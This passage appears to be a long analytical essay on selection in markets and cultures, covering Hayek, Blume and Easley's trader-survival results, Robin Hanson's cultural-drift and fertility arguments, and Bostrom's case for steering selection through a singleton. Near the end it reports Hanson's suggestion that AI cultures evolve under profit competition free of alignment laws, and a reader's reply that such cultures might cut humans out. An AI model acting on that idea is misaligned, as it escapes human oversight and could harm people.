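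Hayek supports his account with history. He blames Rome's decline on a central administration that displaced free enterprise, and says imperial China made its great advances when government control weakened. Modern industry grew up in Italian and Dutch towns and in lightly governed England. These cases are suggestive, but he chose them to illustrate a theory, and his own example of Corinth and Carthage counts against it. They were the most advanced commercial centres of their region, but the more warlike Romans conquered both.

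Hayek could reply that the traders' rules outlived the traders, since Rome went on to develop a strong law of private property. But then the group that followed the rules was not what survived. *The Evolution of the Market*, a commentary on Hayek, raises this difficulty by asking how a faster-growing group is supposed to "supersede" a slower one. Conquerors may kill the losers or force the winning rules on them. The commentary suggests that selection may not operate on groups of people at all, and that what needs explaining is how rules survive and spread.

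### Vanberg's missing mechanism

The economist Viktor Vanberg made a more basic criticism in *Spontaneous Market Order and Social Rules* (1986). Hayek's argument requires groups to adopt rules that benefit the group but disadvantage the individuals who follow them, and Vanberg objects that Hayek gives no mechanism for this. If honesty helps everyone but each person does better by cheating, it isn't clear why honesty would spread within a group.

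A small example shows what such a mechanism has to overcome. Two groups have 100 people each. In the first, 80 people follow a rule that lowers their own growth, and in the second, 20 do. Each person's growth factor is 1 plus half the share of rule-followers in their group, minus 0.1 if they follow the rule themselves. After one round, the numbers are as follows.

| | Rule-keepers | Others | Rule-keepers' share |
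|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 80 → 104 | 20 → 28 | 80% → 78.8% |
| Second group | 20 → 20 | 80 → 88 | 20% → 18.5% |
| Both together | 100 → 124 | 100 → 116 | 50% → 51.7% |

The share of people who keep the rule falls within each group but rises overall, because the group with more rule-keepers grows faster. So Hayek's idea is coherent. But if the two groups stay separate, the rise is temporary. Within each group, people who ignore the rule always multiply faster than those who keep it, and eventually they make up nearly all of both groups.

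Something has to offset the disadvantage of keeping the rule. Groups might punish cheats, copy more successful neighbours, or split in ways that keep honest people together. Hayek mentions some of these mechanisms, saying that established groups admit newcomers only if they change their conduct, and that authorities enforce the rules, though enforcement has sometimes blocked the next improvement. Each mechanism makes his account more plausible but also changes it. If rulers enforce a rule, it may survive because it suits them. If people copy their neighbours because they see that the neighbours are better off, reason plays a larger part than Hayek suggests.

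### Do markets select for true beliefs?

Financial markets allow a more exact test, because success there is measured in wealth and a belief about the odds is either right or wrong. Alchian and Milton Friedman expected competition to drive out irrational behaviour. In the 1960s Paul Cootner and Eugene Fama applied the idea to investors, arguing that those with mistaken beliefs would lose their money to those with accurate ones until prices reflected the truth. Blume and Easley (2002) point out in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* that it took decades for anyone to analyse this argument carefully.

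Their result is that accuracy is only half of what counts. They give it a simple form in *The Market Organism* (2006), which assigns each trader a survival index:

**s = log β − Σ p log(p / b)**

Here β is the trader's discount factor, the weight they give to consumption next period relative to consumption now. More patient traders have a higher β and save more. For each possible outcome, p is the true probability and b is the probability the trader assigns to it. The sum over all outcomes is the relative entropy of the trader's beliefs from the truth, which is zero if the beliefs are exactly right and grows as they get worse. If a trader's index is below the highest in the market, that trader's consumption shrinks towards zero.

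Suppose two traders bet on repeated tosses of a fair coin. One believes, correctly, that the chance of heads is 0.5. The other believes it is 0.6 but is more patient.

| | Correct trader | Mistaken trader |
|---|---|---|
| Believed chance of heads | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Discount factor, β | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| log β | −0.051 | −0.020 |
| Relative entropy | 0 | 0.020 |
| Survival index | −0.051 | −0.041 |

The mistaken trader ends up with nearly all the wealth. If both traders have logarithmic utility, each invests a fraction β of their wealth every round and divides it between heads and tails according to their beliefs. When the coin lands heads, the mistaken trader's wealth relative to the other's is multiplied by (0.98 × 0.6) / (0.95 × 0.5), or about 1.24. When it lands tails, this ratio is multiplied by about 0.83. With equal numbers of heads and tails, it grows by about 1.1% per toss.

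This takes time. If the two start with equal wealth, the correct trader still has a 31% chance of being ahead after 100 tosses, and about 5% after 1,000. But in the long run the mistaken trader's beliefs determine the price, and a claim that pays out on heads costs one and a half times as much as one that pays out on tails. If both traders were equally patient, the correct one would win, but the mistaken trader needs a discount factor of only about 0.97 to make up for the error. The correct trader loses because they prefer to spend more of their money sooner, which isn't foolish.

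The theorem requires several conditions:

1. Markets are complete, so traders can buy a claim on every possible outcome.
2. Traders maximise expected utility, discounted over time. Extra consumption is always worth something, but less as consumption rises, and it becomes enormously valuable as consumption approaches zero.
3. Total resources stay between fixed positive limits, and every trader always has some income.
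4. No trader gives zero probability to something that can happen.
5. In this simple version, each outcome is an independent draw with fixed odds, and traders do not learn.

A trader needs the highest index to survive, but having it is not always enough. If one trader believes that a fair coin has a 0.4 chance of landing heads, and an equally patient trader believes the chance is 0.6, their indices tie. Wealth swings between them for ever, and the price keeps returning close to each wrong belief. With more than three possible outcomes, a trader who shares the highest index can still vanish if its beliefs lie between those of the others who share it.

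Selection can also destroy information. While the traders who put the chance of heads at 0.4 and 0.6 are equally rich, their errors cancel and the market price gives the correct 0.5. If one of them is slightly more patient, that trader takes over the market and the price becomes wrong. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* argues more generally that a market which selects the single most accurate trader loses whatever accuracy came from balancing opposite biases. It studies how that accuracy might return when some traders take account of the market consensus.

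### When markets are incomplete or conditions change

No real market sells a claim on every possible outcome, and certainly not on every event of the next century. Blume and Easley find that when markets are incomplete, accurate traders can lose to less accurate ones who are equally patient. Someone who is too optimistic about an asset may save so much to buy it that the extra saving outweighs the bad investment. With a different utility function, someone too pessimistic may do the same. Accurate traders could bet against that specific mistake in a complete market, but in an incomplete one that bet may not exist. Attitudes to risk also affect survival in incomplete markets, although they don't under the original theorem.

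Changing the assumption about preferences can also overturn the result. The standard theory uses one quantity to describe both how much people dislike risk and how willing they are to shift spending between periods. Borovička (2020) separates the two in *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences* and finds that traders with less accurate beliefs can dominate or coexist with more accurate ones under a broad range of plausible assumptions. In the model in *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026), whether imperfect reasoners last depends on how they and the other type of trader affect each other and on differences in the frictions the two types face.

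*Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) examines a further problem, which arises when investors learn. Some of the investors it studies are Bayesians, who start with a list of possible models of the world and shift weight towards those that fit the evidence. Others use "no-regret" methods, which assume much less about how the world works. Regret is how far an investor's growth lags behind that of the best fixed strategy chosen with hindsight. To survive, an investor must keep their regret within a constant amount of every competitor's.

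If the true model is on the Bayesian's list, the Bayesian drives out the no-regret learner, even one whose regret grows extremely slowly. If the list omits the true model, the Bayesian almost surely loses, however small the error. Even a Bayesian who was right can do very badly after the odds change, because it now gives almost no probability to the model that has become true. A long stable period could therefore eliminate the no-regret learners shortly before they were needed. The paper proposes hybrid strategies that keep unlikely models alive or switch methods when the Bayesian falls behind.

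### What follows from a Darwinian view of society

Bagg assumes for the sake of argument that every social practice worth studying is an adaptation, and concludes that this would do very little to explain particular practices. Perhaps migrants go to the United States for the opportunities of capitalism, while recruits joined Islamic State because they rejected capitalist modernity. Both are plausible accounts of how a group attracts members, but they point to opposite causes. Biologists can often test such ideas by experiment, but no one can randomly assign religions to societies. We therefore learn little about what a custom is good for from the fact that it has lasted.

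Bagg argues that an adaptive practice is only sure to spread well, and may not benefit anybody. Advanced weapons and hierarchical states spread across the world because societies without them risked conquest by societies that had them. One society could decline to use them, as some say Ming China did when it gave up its voyages of exploration, but another would eventually take them up. Bagg therefore thinks that to prevent a harmful practice, people have to change the conditions that make it successful, because persuading individuals one at a time to give it up will not work.

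Hayek himself says that competition works well only if competitors follow rules and do not resort to force. Vanberg likewise insists that there is no "market as such", only markets with particular rules. A bakery may gain customers by burning down its rival, but the law against arson makes baking better bread a more promising strategy. Different rules would have favoured different competitors, and someone has to decide which rules to enforce, so the argument from ignorance does not justify treating the outcome as determined by nature alone.

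*The Evolution of Order and the Role of the Individual*, a commentary on *The Fatal Conceit*, recommends the book as required reading but calls it "not very helpful in giving clear advice as to how to act". That criticism is too harsh where a failed trial does little harm. If ten cities want to reduce traffic, Hayek's argument favours letting them try ten different schemes over having a ministry impose one, because the cities will discover things the ministry could not have known and can then copy the best scheme. The argument is much weaker as a reason to accept whatever wins when the loser disappears for good. Like the trader who was wrong about the coin, the winner has shown only that it could survive that contest under those rules.

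## The argument that values which cannot compete will not last

Robin Hanson's argument is about what anyone can hope to achieve under competition. He does not claim that the winners of a contest are better than the losers. He develops the argument in posts on his blog, Overcoming Bias, which together make the most detailed current case for working with selection.

### Carriers that last

"Social Darwinism" is an old name for attempts to draw personal and political advice from the struggle for existence. Hanson's version, in *Neo Social Darwinism*, has four steps:

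1. There is something, X, that you want to promote long after you die.
2. You will not be there to do it, so you must promote some Y now. Y must either last into that future or give rise to other things, Z, that do, and Y or Z must then tend to promote X.
3. Natural selection is our main account of which things last and what they give rise to. It also explains why you want X in the first place.
4. So you should guess where selection is heading, and look for ways to tilt it towards things that will promote X.

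Suppose a violinist wants people to be playing string quartets in 500 years. She founds a school, and its pupils later found schools of their own. Her plan works only if these schools compete successfully for pupils and money and also keep teaching quartets. Hanson adds that the people most likely to share your goal in the future are people like you, so a common way to promote a goal is to promote more people like yourself. For the violinist, this might mean having children and giving them lessons.

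People can also try to influence the future by living for a very long time, making durable objects or signing long-term contracts, but Hanson thinks these methods have limited effect over long periods. Religions and technical standards can last longer, but anyone who starts one is taking part in cultural competition.

Hanson compares people who care only about the present to a drug addict who seeks pleasure now and may die within months. The comparison is unfair, because the addict loses years of his own life and someone who ignores the year 2500 does not. Hanson admits that few people care much about what happens after they die, beyond the effects on their children and grandchildren.

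Many people associate social Darwinism with war, racism and genocide. Hanson replies that these are not obviously good strategies, since they invite retaliation and the victims might have been more useful as allies. Keeping to your principles when you could gain by betraying them can also be a winning strategy. But he says he cannot guarantee that his approach will never recommend war, racism or genocide. Anyone who wants that guarantee has to add a moral limit from outside his approach.

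Hanson concedes that his argument treats selection only as a means and leaves the choice of ultimate end, X, open. But he predicts that evolutionary considerations will dominate people's strategies so much that those considerations will seem nearly as important as X. Because people are not very good at telling powerful means from ultimate ends, he expects that evolving well "will seem a lot like an ultimate end".

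That should worry anyone who cares about X. Suppose the violinist's school is losing pupils to a rival that teaches pop guitar. Lowering its fees or opening a nursery would change the carrier but not the quartets. If it drops quartets for guitar, the school survives but no longer passes on what it was meant to carry. By Hanson's second step this is a failure, but governors who have come to treat the school's growth as the goal would count it a success. The loss is harder to notice when the value is less definite. A country might try to preserve "free speech" by adding exceptions until little is left but the phrase. People who take Hanson's advice therefore need to decide early which parts of X they would not give up, even to keep the rest competitive.

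### Longer plans face more competition

In *Long Views Are Competitive*, Hanson distinguishes between what we want and what we must accommodate. Someone who cares only about the next 24 hours can skip work, food and even water to spend the day making art. Someone planning for ten years has to eat, earn a living and keep their friends. A nation can neglect debt and schooling during a two-year pandemic, but over a century it has to consider how its birth rate, savings and institutions compare with those of its rivals. Hanson complains that most people who claim to take long views debate what they want and assume that someone will be able to control competition.

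The arithmetic supports him up to a point, because small disadvantages compound, as they did for the firms that paid for leisure. If a way of life starts out as common as a rival and loses 1% a year relative to it, it will be about 61% as common after 50 years and less than 1% as common after 500. But few disadvantages stay the same for that long, because technology, laws and rivals change.

A reader of the post drew the opposite conclusion from the same premises. The reader argued that we do not know how competitive the future will be, but if it is extremely competitive, everything may settle into the same outcome whatever we do now. Our choices therefore matter mainly in futures with little competition, and we should plan for those. This is a good reply if fierce competition has only one possible outcome. If it has several, early choices might affect which one comes about, and Hanson's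 advice to study the competition would be useful.

### Minds that know they want descendants

Hanson's *On Evolved Values* makes the more disturbing prediction that, with enough further evolution, our descendants, whether biological or artificial, will know explicitly that they value having more descendants. Selection favours creatures that behave, in the environments where they evolved, as if they had accurate beliefs and wanted more descendants than their rivals. Humans do not consciously have that aim, but we have a jumble of habits and desires that used to produce much the same behaviour.

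His reason is that a simple, abstract goal works better in varied and changing conditions. For example, the desire for sex reliably led to children until people had contraception. A mind that wanted descendants as such would have kept having them.

Hanson argues that changing the rules of the contest would change only which tactics succeed. If mobs punish anyone who breaks their norms, selection will favour people who please mobs. If a democratic world government decides who may reproduce, selection will favour people who gain influence over that government. By the same reasoning, he argues, someone who builds a useful bridge but has fewer descendants in the long run as a result makes such generosity rarer in later generations. He therefore asks whether civilisation is better off with more generous acts today and fewer in the future.

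He sees two possible exceptions. First, there may be many stable outcomes, and in some of them the behaviour that maximises reproduction might also serve other values, though he thinks this would be hard to maintain. Second, a civilisation could stop evolution, but this would require a strong civilisation-wide government, and he fears it would lead to slow decay.

The prediction is plausible but does not follow from selection alone. The pupils in the violinist's schools might have large families because they understand that quartets need players. They would then be following Hanson's advice without valuing descendants for their own sake. They would lose out to people who do value descendants that way only if the time and money they spent on music slowed their population growth, and Hanson does not estimate how large that effect would be.

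The philosopher Agnes Callard questions whether selection can give us purposes in *Purposes*, an episode of Minds Almost Meeting, the podcast she makes with Hanson. Round objects collect at the bottom of a hill, but it would be odd to conclude that the hill was trying to put them there. She says selection has no goals either. It can give people inclinations, but a purpose is something a person judges to be good. Hanson agrees that hills have no goals but replies that people do. If rocks had goals, we should expect those at the bottom to have goals that make rocks roll downhill. In the same way, he argues, we should expect selection to have shaped our ideas of the good as well as our appetites.

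This reply supports a prediction about which goals will be common, but it doesn't show that those goals are good. A reader of *Neo Social Darwinism* raises a similar objection to Hanson's claim that it makes much less sense to see morals as independent of evolution now that we know cultural evolution produced them. The reader answers that cultures also learned physics through an evolutionary process, but the truths of physics don't depend on that process, and a moral realist will say the same of moral truths.

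The objection shows that the origin of a moral belief does not settle whether it is true. It gives less reason to expect that true moral beliefs will prevail. Bridges fall down when engineers get their physics wrong, but it is not clear that a society with false moral beliefs suffers any comparable consequence.

### Cultural drift

Hanson also thinks the process that used to keep cultures competitive has broken down. In *Our Big Oops*, he compares a culture to a car on a winding road. The car can stay on the road if it is slow enough and its steering responds quickly, but it will eventually go off if the road becomes more winding while the steering gets looser. Cultures are steered by selection among many variants, and Hanson thinks all the conditions for that selection have worsened over the past three centuries.

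| Condition | Three hundred years ago | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | Hundreds of thousands of largely independent peasant cultures | A few hundred national cultures, now dominated by a single world elite culture |
| Selection pressure | War, famine and disease, with neighbours quickly replacing cultures that failed | Peace, health and wealth, so that cultures hardly ever die and differences in fertility are the main pressure left |
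| Change in the environment | Population doubled about every thousand years | The world economy doubles in less than twenty years |
| Change from within | Peasants were reluctant to change | People admire activists who change norms for reasons mostly unrelated to survival |

Hanson is concerned with norms that individuals find hard to change alone, such as when to marry, how to raise children and what earns respect. People still copy those with high status, but he thinks the markers of status have drifted away from anything that helps a culture last. The argument does not apply to new products and working practices, which firms can easily try out, and he thinks innovation of that kind is going better than ever.

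Hanson uses "drift" more broadly than geneticists do, to include predictable change as well as random change. He thinks farming societies pushed people away from their natural inclinations, and that now the pressure has eased, we are returning to the habits of foragers, with more leisure, travel, democracy and promiscuity, and less war, religion and self-control. Many readers will regard several of these changes as improvements. When Hanson calls them maladaptive, he means only that cultures with these habits may not last.

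Hanson suspects that cultural drift also contributes to mental illness, drug addiction, excessive regulation and overspending on education and medicine. These are much weaker evidence than fertility, because each has many other possible causes and its effect on a culture's survival is uncertain. He also gives no measure of how many distinct cultures there are. Norms on marriage and religion still differ widely between Sweden and Saudi Arabia, even if national elites wear the same suits and attend the same universities.

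### What the fertility figures show

Fertility has fallen further than many demographers expected. The average woman had about 5.3 children in 1963 and has about 2.2 now, according to United Nations figures cited in James's *In 1963, the average woman…* (2026). A population needs about 2.1 children per woman to replace itself where few children die, and slightly more where child mortality is higher. Space Daily's *More than two-thirds of the world's people…* (2026) reports that 131 of the 237 countries and areas the UN tracks are below 2.1 and together contain about 68% of the world's people.

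The UN expects world fertility to fall below replacement around 2050. In *Terra Incognita*, the economists Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) estimate that it probably already has. The Chinese outlet Red Star News (2026) reports that world population peaks at 9.0 billion in 2056 in their model, while the UN projects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. It also reports that they found the underlying fertility trend still falling in 219 countries and territories, with no clear sign of lasting stability in any.

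This fits Hanson's view that something is wrong worldwide, but not necessarily his explanation of it. Economists have proposed several others:

- In *The Luxury of Children* (2026), Fernández-Villaverde argues that modern life has turned children from an economic necessity into a luxury. Many rich countries now have higher birth rates than many poor ones, which reverses the old pattern.
- Kearney and Levine (2025), in *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?*, attribute the decline to "shifting priorities". Norms about work, parenting, gender roles and leisure have changed, and parenthood has become less central to adult life.
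- Goldin (2025), in *The Downside of Fertility*, explains the falls from the 1970s to the early 2000s by women's greater autonomy and a mismatch with what men want. If men seem unlikely to give up traditional roles, some women with careers delay having children, often too long, or have none.

Kearney and Levine come closest to Hanson because they emphasise norms. But norms could have changed in this way even in a world with thousands of separate cultures, if all of them had contraception, schools and paid work for women. Hanson could reply that a few of those cultures would have kept large families and soon outgrown the rest. The dispute is then about how quickly selection would have corrected the change.

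A habit can spread even while it reduces the number of children its followers have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* gives an example from Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman's work on the spread of small families in Italy. If women had learned family size only from their own mothers, large families should have prevailed, because mothers of large families would have had more daughters to copy them. Small families could spread because women also learned from their peers and from other women of their mothers' generation.

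The small-family norm has been extremely successful if the norm itself is treated as the unit of selection. Hanson answers this in *On Evolved Values* by imagining someone whose actions spread the colour purple. If purple does not help the people and habits that promote it to reproduce, they will dwindle, and eventually purple will too. This argument holds if the norm depends on a fixed group of carriers, but it fails for as long as children from larger families keep adopting the norm.

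### Could births recover without cultural competition?

If governments or changing tastes can raise birth rates, selection among cultures doesn't need to. But Goldin notes that most of the few increases in recent history followed wars or economic downturns, and that policies have rarely produced lasting ones. When Romania suddenly banned abortion in 1967, births rose sharply, but not for long. Eberstadt and Norrick (2026), in *Will Nothing Stop the Incredible Global Birth Crash?*, see no hint of when, if ever, birth rates will recover.

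Some ideas remain untested, though, including one that is partly Hanson's. Halberstadt (2026), in *Revisiting Hansonian Fertility Policy*, describes a proposal to give parents a share of the taxes their children will pay, while phasing out state pensions to cover the cost. Hanson suggested letting parents sell that share for cash when they need it. Halberstadt doubts that voters would give up their pensions, and expects many parents to feel that profiting from a child is taboo. He proposes instead that the government auction a percentage of each newborn's future income tax to companies and give the proceeds to the parents.

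Such a scheme would not need any culture to die out. Whether it would work depends partly on why births have fallen. A large payment could make a big difference if parents want more children but cannot afford them, though it might achieve much less if Kearney and Levine are right that people have come to want other things more. Hanson has good reason to doubt that the problem will solve itself, but the failure of past policies does not show that only competition between cultures can solve it.

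### The forecast

If present trends continue, Hanson expects the world's population and economy to peak and then shrink, and innovation to stop. Small, insular religious groups with large families, such as the Amish and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews), would dominate the world within a few centuries. He compares them to the early Christians, who he says doubled about every twenty years for three centuries and took over the Roman Empire. The new majority would then grow rich and peaceful and build its own world culture, which would begin to drift in turn.

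A group of one million people that doubled every twenty years would number about eight billion after 260 years. But that growth depends heavily on how many of its children stay. If an extra quarter of the group left in each twenty-year period, it would grow by half instead of doubling, and would take about 445 years to reach the same size. If an extra half left, it would not grow at all. The comparison with Rome is also loose, because the early Christians gained many members by conversion, while the Amish grow almost entirely through births.

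The prediction about innovation comes from economic models in which people produce new ideas. If a population of N₀ shrinks at a constant rate r, the total number of person-years still to come is N₀/r. For nine billion people and a decline of 1% a year, that is 900 billion person-years, as many as a steady population of nine billion would live in a century. If each person-year can improve technology by at most a fixed percentage, technology eventually levels off, however long the shrinking population lasts.

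*Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an essay by a blogger who interviewed Hanson, treats this as the weakest part of his argument. It notes that Charles Jones, the economist whose paper Hanson relies on, wrote that his results "are not a forecast". It also quotes Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, two leading researchers on cultural evolution, who think that universities and other specialised institutions have made progress less dependent on population. Boyd says he would worry more if there were only 100,000 people left. Hanson replies that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics, but that does not answer the point about institutions. Britain began the Industrial Revolution with a fairly small population, so population size alone cannot explain where innovation happens.

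Machines could also replace the missing researchers. Hanson accepts that cheap human-level AI arriving before the decline went too far would keep the economy growing and innovating. He doubted it would come within the 50 to 100 years he thinks we have, a view the essay calls "quite pessimistic given recent progress". AI has since advanced quickly enough to make a long halt in innovation the least likely part of the forecast.

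### Whose loss would it be?

*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a forum post about a talk Hanson gave in 2024, asks why he regards the Amish inheriting the Earth as a failure of cultural evolution. A better adapted culture would have replaced a poorly adapted one, which is how selection is supposed to work. The losses Hanson mentions, such as liberality and several centuries of innovation, are losses by the standards of the culture that would be disappearing.

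Hanson largely agrees in his reply. He says a very different successor would discard things we value about our culture, so we have reason to prevent its fall, as Romans who loved their culture did. He takes the outside view to show people that their culture is in danger. He adds that because our culture is now global, its collapse would probably be widely destructive.

This makes his position clearer and more modest. The argument now treats adaptation as a way to preserve things he already values, not as good in itself. A more adaptive culture could therefore be a worse one. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* reports that he expects truth-seeking, which he holds sacred, to be among the things lost. If our culture could last only by giving up truth-seeking, he would have little reason to want the adaptive version. The essay suggests a narrower remedy, preserving learning through a dark age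 in something like monasteries.

### Restoring selection, among people or machines

Hanson admits that most of his remedies are unattractive. Splitting the world into many small, insular groups would restore variety but would be hard to enforce and bad for innovation. More war, poverty and disease might restore selection pressure but would cause terrible suffering.

Hanson would also like capitalism to control more of what culture controls now. The usual objection is that investors are short-sighted, which he blames partly on the law. In the interview, he says that a nineteenth-century British ruling stopped people from setting up foundations that simply reinvest their returns. Without such limits, he argues, these foundations would grow faster than the economy and push interest rates down to the economy's growth rate. Distant profits would then be worth much more to investors. The mechanism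 resembles Blume and Easley's result that patient traders end up with most of the wealth, and it is limited in the same way, because a patient owner will care about returns in 200 years but not necessarily about anything else.

He is more hopeful about machines. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, he considers both human-level AI and "ems", software emulations of human brains. Most people strongly oppose letting capitalism control much more of human life, but they seem more willing to let it control the lives of AIs. Competition for profit could then push AI cultures to adapt, if they were free to evolve separately from ours. He thinks people could prevent this if they love AIs so much that they protect them from the market as they protect humans, or fear them so much that they pass laws tying AIs to human culture in the name of alignment.

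One reader asked why anyone would want AI cultures to be more adaptive, when the obvious adaptation would be to cut humans out. The reader also pointed out that "adaptive" has several meanings. A culture may be good at spreading, it may help its human members have children, or it may lead an AI to earn money for its owner and so be copied more. Success in one does not imply success in the others.

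The remedy also fits awkwardly with Hanson's advice in *Neo Social Darwinism* to find carriers that will both last and promote X. AI cultures shaped by profit might last very well, but they would promote string quartets or open inquiry only where doing so was profitable. A person who followed his four steps and expected free AI cultures to abandon X would have good reason to support the alignment laws that Hanson regards as an obstacle.

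## The argument for steering selection, and what steering would cost

Hanson wants people to work out where selection is heading and find a place for their values there. Bostrom's essay *The Future of Human Evolution* starts from a similar forecast but gives nearly the opposite advice, which is to change what selection favours. Bostrom argues that competition could destroy what we value, though he does not think this is inevitable. He also argues that a free market would not reliably prevent it and that the remedy would need global coordination.

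### Two bad outcomes

In the earlier outsourcing scenario, software minds buy specialised modules until no complete mind is left. The first purchases are ordinary. An accountant buys a module to do her arithmetic, then another to write her letters. Later she pays for one that examines her goals and runs her affairs better than she can. She and her customers gain from every purchase. Nobody knows which faculties consciousness depends on, so nobody could say which purchase would end hers, and the business would carry on as before.

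In Bostrom's other scenario, the minds stay conscious but stop enjoying themselves. People joke, dance, play games and fall in love because the dispositions to do so helped our ancestors, or came with traits that did. Those dispositions may not help in a future economy. The fittest way to live might be intense, repetitive work without a break, to raise some measure of output by a tiny fraction.

How bad this would be depends partly on how the work felt. Assadi suggests that software minds might evolve to do their jobs better by enjoying the work more, or by becoming more afraid of doing it badly. Either trait would spread if it raised output, and the scenario gives no reason to expect one over the other. A world of contented drudges would still lack most of what people value, but it would be far better than a world of frightened ones.

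### Why present life is a poor guide

Bostrom uses "eudaemonic agents" for those that keep consciousness and activities worth having for their own sake. Most humans qualify. Bostrom argues that our success so far should not reassure us, because human life today is far from evolutionary equilibrium, the state in which no available variant could spread at the expense of those already common. For example, a man whose behaviour maximised his descendants would donate to every sperm bank that accepted him, but few men do, because our desires evolved before sperm banks existed.

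The gap can last because human generations are long. Suppose 1% of a population has an inherited trait that gives its carriers 1% more offspring per generation than everyone else. The trait needs about 920 generations to reach 99% of the population. At 25 years per generation, that takes 23,000 years, roughly twice as long as people have farmed. In software that copied itself once a day, a trait with the same advantage would reach 99% in two and a half years. The copies would need computers, but they could take over machines from slower-growing rivals. The leisure and art that survive today are therefore weak evidence about what would survive among software minds.

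Bostrom describes two kinds of loss for eudaemonic agents: dying out, and holding a shrinking share of a growing world. The second is milder, but it can lead to the first, because a group with a millionth of the world's wealth survives only as long as the rest leave it alone. Eudaemonic agents could therefore be at risk even if they double in number while everyone else multiplies a thousandfold, an outcome in which a person who cares only about harm to existing individuals may see nothing wrong.

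### Why a free market might not protect them

Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that eudaemonic agents would be safe, even though they would start with nearly all the property. The argument that they would be safe is that they could live on the income from it and let harder workers run the economy. If they owned scarce things such as land or energy, growth elsewhere would raise their rents. Their share of the property might fall, but on this view they would always have enough to live on.

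**Property rights are imperfect.** Owners lose property through theft, war, taxation and revolution. If the chance of losing everything is only 0.1% a year, an estate has less than a 1% chance of lasting 5,000 years. Owners can also lose out when everyone obeys the law. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, a defence of markets and democracy for the far future, point out that neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today, despite their huge early advantages. They add that an owner who hoards a resource gives others a reason to invent substitutes. They mean to reassure people who fear monopoly, but the same points give anyone who plans to live on an inheritance for ever reason to worry.

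**Values change.** People who have enough to live on may still want more, or want to keep up with their neighbours. Someone who buys one module to manage her investments may go on to buy several more and become an outsourcer. Some outsourcers might change back, but they would grow faster in the meantime, so the eudaemonic share could fall even if equal numbers moved in each direction.

**Each agent can leave the effort to others.** Eudaemonic agents could agree to hire one another, or pay into a fund that supports their way of life. Suppose there are 1,000 of them, and each coin paid into the fund brings every member a benefit worth 0.002 coins. The coin produces two coins' worth of benefit in total, but the member who paid it gets back only 0.002, so everyone would prefer the others to pay. Like the rule-keepers in Hayek's groups, those who paid would also grow more slowly than those who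 didn't.

### Changing what is fit

The first of two remedies Bostrom considers is to prevent non-eudaemonic types from arising. Accurate copying could prevent accidental variants among software minds, and laws could forbid deliberate ones. He argues that this would not be enough, because people already differ in their ambition and their taste for leisure, so selection could still favor some types over others even if no new ones appeared. A ban on all new types would also block beneficial ones, which nobody can reliably identify in advance.

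His preferred remedy is to allow variation but change its consequences. A government could tax non-eudaemonic types and subsidise eudaemonic ones until the eudaemonic types were at least as fit as the others. In the earlier example, firms that offered leisure had a growth factor of 1.0 and the others 1.1. A government could tax the faster-growing firms after each round and give the proceeds to the slower ones, at a rate that makes both grow equally.

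| Leisure-giving firms' share of the economy | Tax on the other firms | Growth factor for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | 1.09 |
| 50% | 4.5% | 1.05 |
| 90% | 8.2% | 1.01 |

The share of leisure stays constant at these rates and rises at slightly higher ones. Protecting a small minority costs little, but protecting a way of life that most people follow requires a heavier tax on the few who don't and slows growth across the whole economy.

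The government also has to recognise what it wants to protect. Leisure is fairly easy to observe, but no one has a test for consciousness, and agents asked whether they are conscious will give whichever answer earns the subsidy. Hanson's point about mobs and governments applies here too, because a new rule changes which tactics succeed. The fittest agents under the tax would be those that passed inspection at the lowest cost, and they might not be the ones worth protecting.

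### Why Bostrom thinks it takes a singleton

The table assumes that the tax applies everywhere. Suppose instead that two regions start at the same size, each with equal numbers of both kinds of firm, and only one region has the tax. After 50 rounds, the untaxed region is about five times as large, and after 100 it is about 50 times as large. The taxed region has preserved its leisure, but it is now a small variant in a larger contest. Bostrom's argument for worldwide control follows from this:

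1. Steering holds back the types that would otherwise grow fastest.
2. A region that steers therefore grows more slowly than a similar region that does not.
3. In time the faster region can outbid, outvote or conquer the slower one.
4. Each region can foresee this, so each has a reason not to steer, even if all of them would like everyone to do it.
5. Steering will last only if something stops every region from opting out.

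That something is a singleton, which Bostrom (2005) defines in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and control major features of its territory, including taxes. A government of the whole Earth would not count if independent space colonies were within reach, because growth could continue there. Bostrom thinks a singleton could also prevent arms races and a wasteful rush to colonise space.

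The argument has gaps at steps 2 and 3. A region might steer without becoming less competitive if what it protected was also useful, as when rested staff work better. A larger neighbour is a threat only if size can overcome defence. But a policy would be fragile if it depended on what the region protected staying useful, and on defence holding against size, for thousands of years.

Step 5 is less demanding than it looks, because Bostrom's singleton can take many forms. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or a set of values that all advanced cultures came to share. It could also be a moral code that required its followers to favour one another, so that joining became advantageous once enough others had joined. A singleton could contain many independent groups with different goals, and a machine singleton might only enforce a few background conditions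 that its inhabitants hardly noticed.

With a definition this broad, the conclusion comes close to saying that a worldwide problem needs worldwide coordination. Assadi treats strong coordination between many powers as an alternative to world government, and gives smaller-scale examples. In the 1970s, fishers at Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences and divided the water into numbered spots. They drew lots for their starting places, and each boat then moved along by one spot a day, so that everyone had a turn at the best ones. The fishers policed the scheme themselves. Governments also agreed to limit CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer, without a world state to force them. A treaty strong enough to steer selection might well count as one of Bostrom's singletons, so Bostrom's argument does not establish that steering needs a world state. Such a treaty would be much harder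 to keep, though, because a region that cheats may eventually outgrow all the others, whereas a fisher who cheats gains a day's catch.

### The costs of a single authority

Bostrom gives much of the case against singletons himself. When one state adopts a ruinous policy, its rivals overtake it, its people leave, new ideas arrive from abroad, and reformers can point to better-run countries. None of these checks would exist under a bad singleton. The Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, similarly argues in its *cosmopolitan case against world government* that a world government would end "foot voting", in which people choose a government by moving to it. The institute warns that the result could be a tyranny with no escape.

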